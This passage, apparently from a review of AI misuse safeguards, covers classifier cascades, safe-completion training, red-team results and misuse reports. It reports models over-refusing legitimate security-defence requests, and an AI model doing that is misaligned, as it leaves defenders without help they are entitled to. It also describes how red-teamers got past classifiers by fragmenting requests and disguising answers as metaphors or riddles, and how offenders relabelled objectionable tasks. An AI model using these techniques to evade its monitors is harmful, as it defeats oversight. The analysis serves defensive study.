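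It is hard to keep false alarms rare when a filter checks each request against a long list. Suppose the list has 500 entries, and a harmless request has a one in a thousand chance of matching each entry by mistake. If those chances were independent, the filter would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, of harmless requests. To keep the total at 1%, the chance of a mistaken match would have to be about one in 50,000 for each entry.

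The system would also have to work on requests with missing parts. Khojasteh and colleagues used complete stories, whereas the Merlot question leaves out both the relation and one of its arguments. If the language model that writes the descriptions can't infer "remove", the matching program will have nothing useful to match. Existing story tests don't mark which relations correspond, so they can't show whether a system that answered correctly had matched the right ones. A test for screening would need those annotations, as well as harmful and harmless requests in all three indirect forms.

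Finally, the relational detector would have to outperform a simpler alternative. If a language model can infer that the Merlot question is about removing wine from a tablecloth, it can state that goal in plain words, as in Ferrao and colleagues' method, and an ordinary guard can check the sentence. Explicit relations would let a reviewer see which part of an analogy led to the verdict, and they might prevent mistakes about who does what to whom. Whether these benefits would justify the extra computation depends on how often the plain sentence contains such mistakes, which nobody seems to have measured for harmful analogies.

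## How deployed safeguards handle requests with unstated aims

A disguised request does harm only if somebody can use the answer, and a usable answer to a question like the Merlot one usually reveals the aim. OpenAI therefore trains its models to limit what they put in an answer, and Anthropic runs separate classifiers that read the answer as the model writes it.

### Training a model to limit its answers

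OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the trouble with refusals using two requests to o3, a model trained to refuse harmful ones. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, whose purpose was slightly more explicit. Karne later measured the same pattern in other models.

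Safe-completion training rewards the content of the answer instead. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h), and the model receives

reward = h × s

Under the imaginary ban on stain removal, complete instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that gave no method but explained that old stains are harder to shift and suggested a dry cleaner might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model would therefore learn to write answers like the last one, and the reward wouldn't depend on whether the user was judged to be honest.

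Under OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing, the model had to refuse if the user seemed to want instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, it has to withhold whatever would make harm materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". If a user states a harmful aim, the model should still refuse, even if the information is otherwise allowed. A user who leaves the same aim unstated can get a general answer, but shouldn't get one they could use to cause harm.

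OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and used a language model to grade the answers. GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so a controlled comparison where only the safety training differed is better evidence. In that comparison, safety improved on prompts with unclear intent and stayed about the same on openly malicious ones.

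The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On a separate sample of prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%. But the researchers sorted their prompts by intent and topic, not by form, so these results don't show how well the method works on analogies.

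### Reading the answer beside the request

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read the request and another to read the answer without the request. The system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two weaknesses that red-teamers (people who test a safeguard by trying to break it) found in that design. Some red-teamers broke a request into scattered, harmless-looking fragments, which the first classifier missed. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes with metaphors or riddles, and the second classifier missed that. This is the most direct evidence that figurative language can get harmful content past the kind of safeguard that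 companies deploy, although the published figures don't show how many attacks relied on it.

As a harmless example, suppose a user asks how to remove a Merlot stain and a model answers, "What a gritter spreads on an icy road." A classifier needs the question to identify this as advice to put salt on the stain, because the answer alone appears to be about winter roads. Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then evaluates the answer in that context as the model generates it.

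Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the system answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | Successful attacks | Per thousand attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
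| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rates in the third column are imprecise because they rest on very few successes. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older design, it would have allowed two or fewer successful attacks about one time in four. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between rounds. Taken together, the newer systems do look harder to beat, with 8 successes in about a million attempts.

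In roughly 1,700 hours of work, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such attacks on the system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Answers that the reader has to translate

An exchange classifier helps most when the request contains the key to the answer. If a user tells the model to write "snow" whenever it means salt, the classifier can read that instruction. The gritter answer is harder to check because its key is general knowledge. The exchange doesn't state that gritters spread salt, so the classifier has to supply that fact and apply the relation to the new case, just as the user does. Checking the answer therefore requires the same kind of inference as checking an analogical request.

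Disguise makes the model worse at the task, though. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It got 74.2% right normally, and 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Guessing would give 25%. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the request, so an analogy could reduce accuracy by more or less than this. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce it less.

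Analogies also lose detail. From the gritter answer, the user learns what to put on the stain but not how much to use or how long to leave it. An analogy can convey an exact ratio, as 3:6::2:4 does, but a long procedure would need many comparisons, and the reader would have to decode all of them correctly. With 20 comparisons and a 95% chance of decoding each one correctly, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A one-word answer is much easier to decode correctly, so analogical answers are probably most dangerous when the user is missing a single fact.

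An answer that is harmless by itself can also contribute to harm. In one case, OpenAI found that Russian-speaking malware developers had requested separate pieces of code, some of them not inherently malicious, which they probably assembled elsewhere. A classifier that judged each exchange separately would have had good reason to pass some of those pieces.

### A cheap probe before a costlier classifier

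The exchange classifier cost half as much again as the system it replaced. Anthropic brought the cost down by putting a cheap filter before an expensive one, the arrangement described earlier. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

In the third system in the table, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the system averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final system starts with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so it averages about 0.055 units, or an eighth as much.

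Anthropic tested the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, and the second stage would have released about 99 of every 100 exchanges that the first-stage probe flagged. The probe can flag exchanges readily because its false alarms use computing time instead of blocking answers.

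For the suspicious exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's. This combination did clearly better than either one alone, whereas pairs of filters in Karne's experiment hardly beat the best single filter. The difference apparently arose because the probe and the classifier shared fewer mistakes than two text classifiers did. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison using the same attacks they tested on, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

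Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a score at every token. An exchange that turns harmful at the end can begin exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that beginning as harmless. Anthropic's researchers average the scores over 16 tokens, then give the position t, with average score zₜ, a weight of

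exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If three positions score −2, −1 and 3, the third gets about 98% of the weight, so a harmless beginning hardly counts. This weighting should suit requests whose aim emerges late, such as a series that only makes sense at its last item, but the study didn't test series.

The best version of the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. But a test on recorded attacks can't show how well the probe would work against attackers who adapt to it. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did.

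As in MAC/FAC, the second stage can't recover what the first one misses. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a lightweight first stage could cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy on a fixed test. But they warned that an attacker might only have to fool the weak first stage.

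Results from Google DeepMind suggest how large this gap could be. Kramár and colleagues built a probe to detect requests about cyber-attacks and compared it with two Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. All three received only the request. In one test, another model rewrote plainly worded attack requests as stories, and an automatic grader checked that the stories still led to harmful answers.

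| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attack requests in story form missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Other short harmless requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The probe was as good as Flash on plain requests but missed twice as many stories. The stories are the closest these tests come to requests with unstated aims, though they aren't analogies.

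Google's two-stage design uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining requests to Flash. Flash handled about 8% of requests, and the combination made slightly fewer errors overall than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare.

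Take the earlier example of 100 harmful requests in a million, and assume that a filter catches 90 of them. The false positive rate then determines how many of its alarms are right:

| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, more than five out of six blocked users have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's 0.05% counts all refusals, including any correct ones, so it isn't quite a false positive rate. But if harmful requests were as rare as in this example, at most 100 of its 500 refusals per million requests could be correct. The true share of harmful requests is unknown, and if it is higher, more of the refusals could be correct.

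Unstated aims make a filter's alarms less reliable. Suppose a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary messages and caught only 40 of the 100 harmful requests in every million because the rest were too indirect. About 7% of its alarms would be right. Its operator could lower the threshold to catch more, as Karne did with WildGuard, but flagging 10% of ordinary messages would mean about 100,000 false alarms per million requests.

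### Defenders whom models refuse to help

Many mistaken refusals affect people who work in computer security, because they ask about the same things as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to language models during a US competition in defending live computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

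The models refused most often on some of the most useful work, at 43.8% for making systems more secure and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. They never refused to help with reading logs. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. The program that counted refusals also overcounted them, classing 50% of a sample of answers as refusals when people classed 35% that way.

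In the study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Detecting these words can't explain most refusals, because the totals imply that only about 120 requests contained them and that those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The presence of these words and of claims to be authorised predicted refusals only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.57), while a numerical summary of the whole request predicted them much better (0.83). Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a request's general closeness to harmful material, which still doesn't distinguish somebody removing an intruder's program from somebody installing one.

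Saying that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 13.7% after the researchers had those mentions removed. At least one rewrite changed other wording too, so the mentions may not explain the whole drop. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of permission seems to rest on about ten requests.

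There is some reason to distrust a user's claim of authorisation, since an attacker can type it as easily as a defender. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, recommends that systems treat authorisation as a separate signal, not as text in a prompt. A company could, for instance, verify a security team's account. Safe completions would help these users less, because someone repairing a compromised server often needs the details that a general answer leaves out.

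### How real offenders phrase their requests

AI laboratories' misuse reports give some idea of how people with harmful aims write their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. In its cyber cases, the offenders mostly gave Claude tasks directly, often through agents working from stored instructions. They don't seem to have used analogies, contrasts or sequences.

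They also do not appear in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two networks that probably operated from China. The networks' operators asked for short comments, cartoons and edits to work reports.

Many offenders leave their aim unstated by asking for something ordinary, which doesn't require an analogy. Romance scammers, for example, used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded more like a native speaker's, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

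Others relabel the part of a request that the model objects to. One Russian-speaking operator had Claude score the staff of a radio station in the Central African Republic on criteria that included politics. When Claude objected to the political part, the operator gave it a neutral name and carried on. The new name didn't change who was judging whom, or for what, so a relational detector should catch this relabeling, which a lexical one could easily miss.

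Users who stated their harmful aims openly sometimes got less help than those who hid them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. In the June report, OpenAI adds that a user asked for a system to monitor people's social media posts. The model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it, the kind of partial answer that safe-completion training rewards.

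In all five biology cases in Anthropic's report, users tried to hide the purpose of their research, as McPhillips reported for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. A scientist can do this without an analogy, by leaving the purpose out. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld the researchers' names partly because it wasn't sure what they were trying to do. A filter that reads one exchange can hardly be expected to determine a user's aim when investigators can't.

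Analogy therefore seems to be either rare among offenders or missing from the record, and it may well be rare. Leaving out the purpose or renaming something takes less effort than inventing a parallel case, and a workflow that runs hundreds of tasks needs precise instructions. Red-teamers turned to metaphors and riddles when they had to get past classifiers built for weapons questions, and most offenders may never face an obstacle like that.

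But the reports could easily miss analogies. Investigations start from something that looked suspicious, and a successful analogy wouldn't look suspicious. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, and organises them by offender and type of harm rather than by wording. The sample is also small. OpenAI (2025) counted just over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Offenders may also use several companies' models for one operation (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2026), so each company sees only part of their requests.

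Reading a random sample of traffic would avoid the first of these problems, but the sample would have to be very large. If harmful requests occur at the same rate and one in 100 of them uses an analogy, a company would have to read about three million requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.
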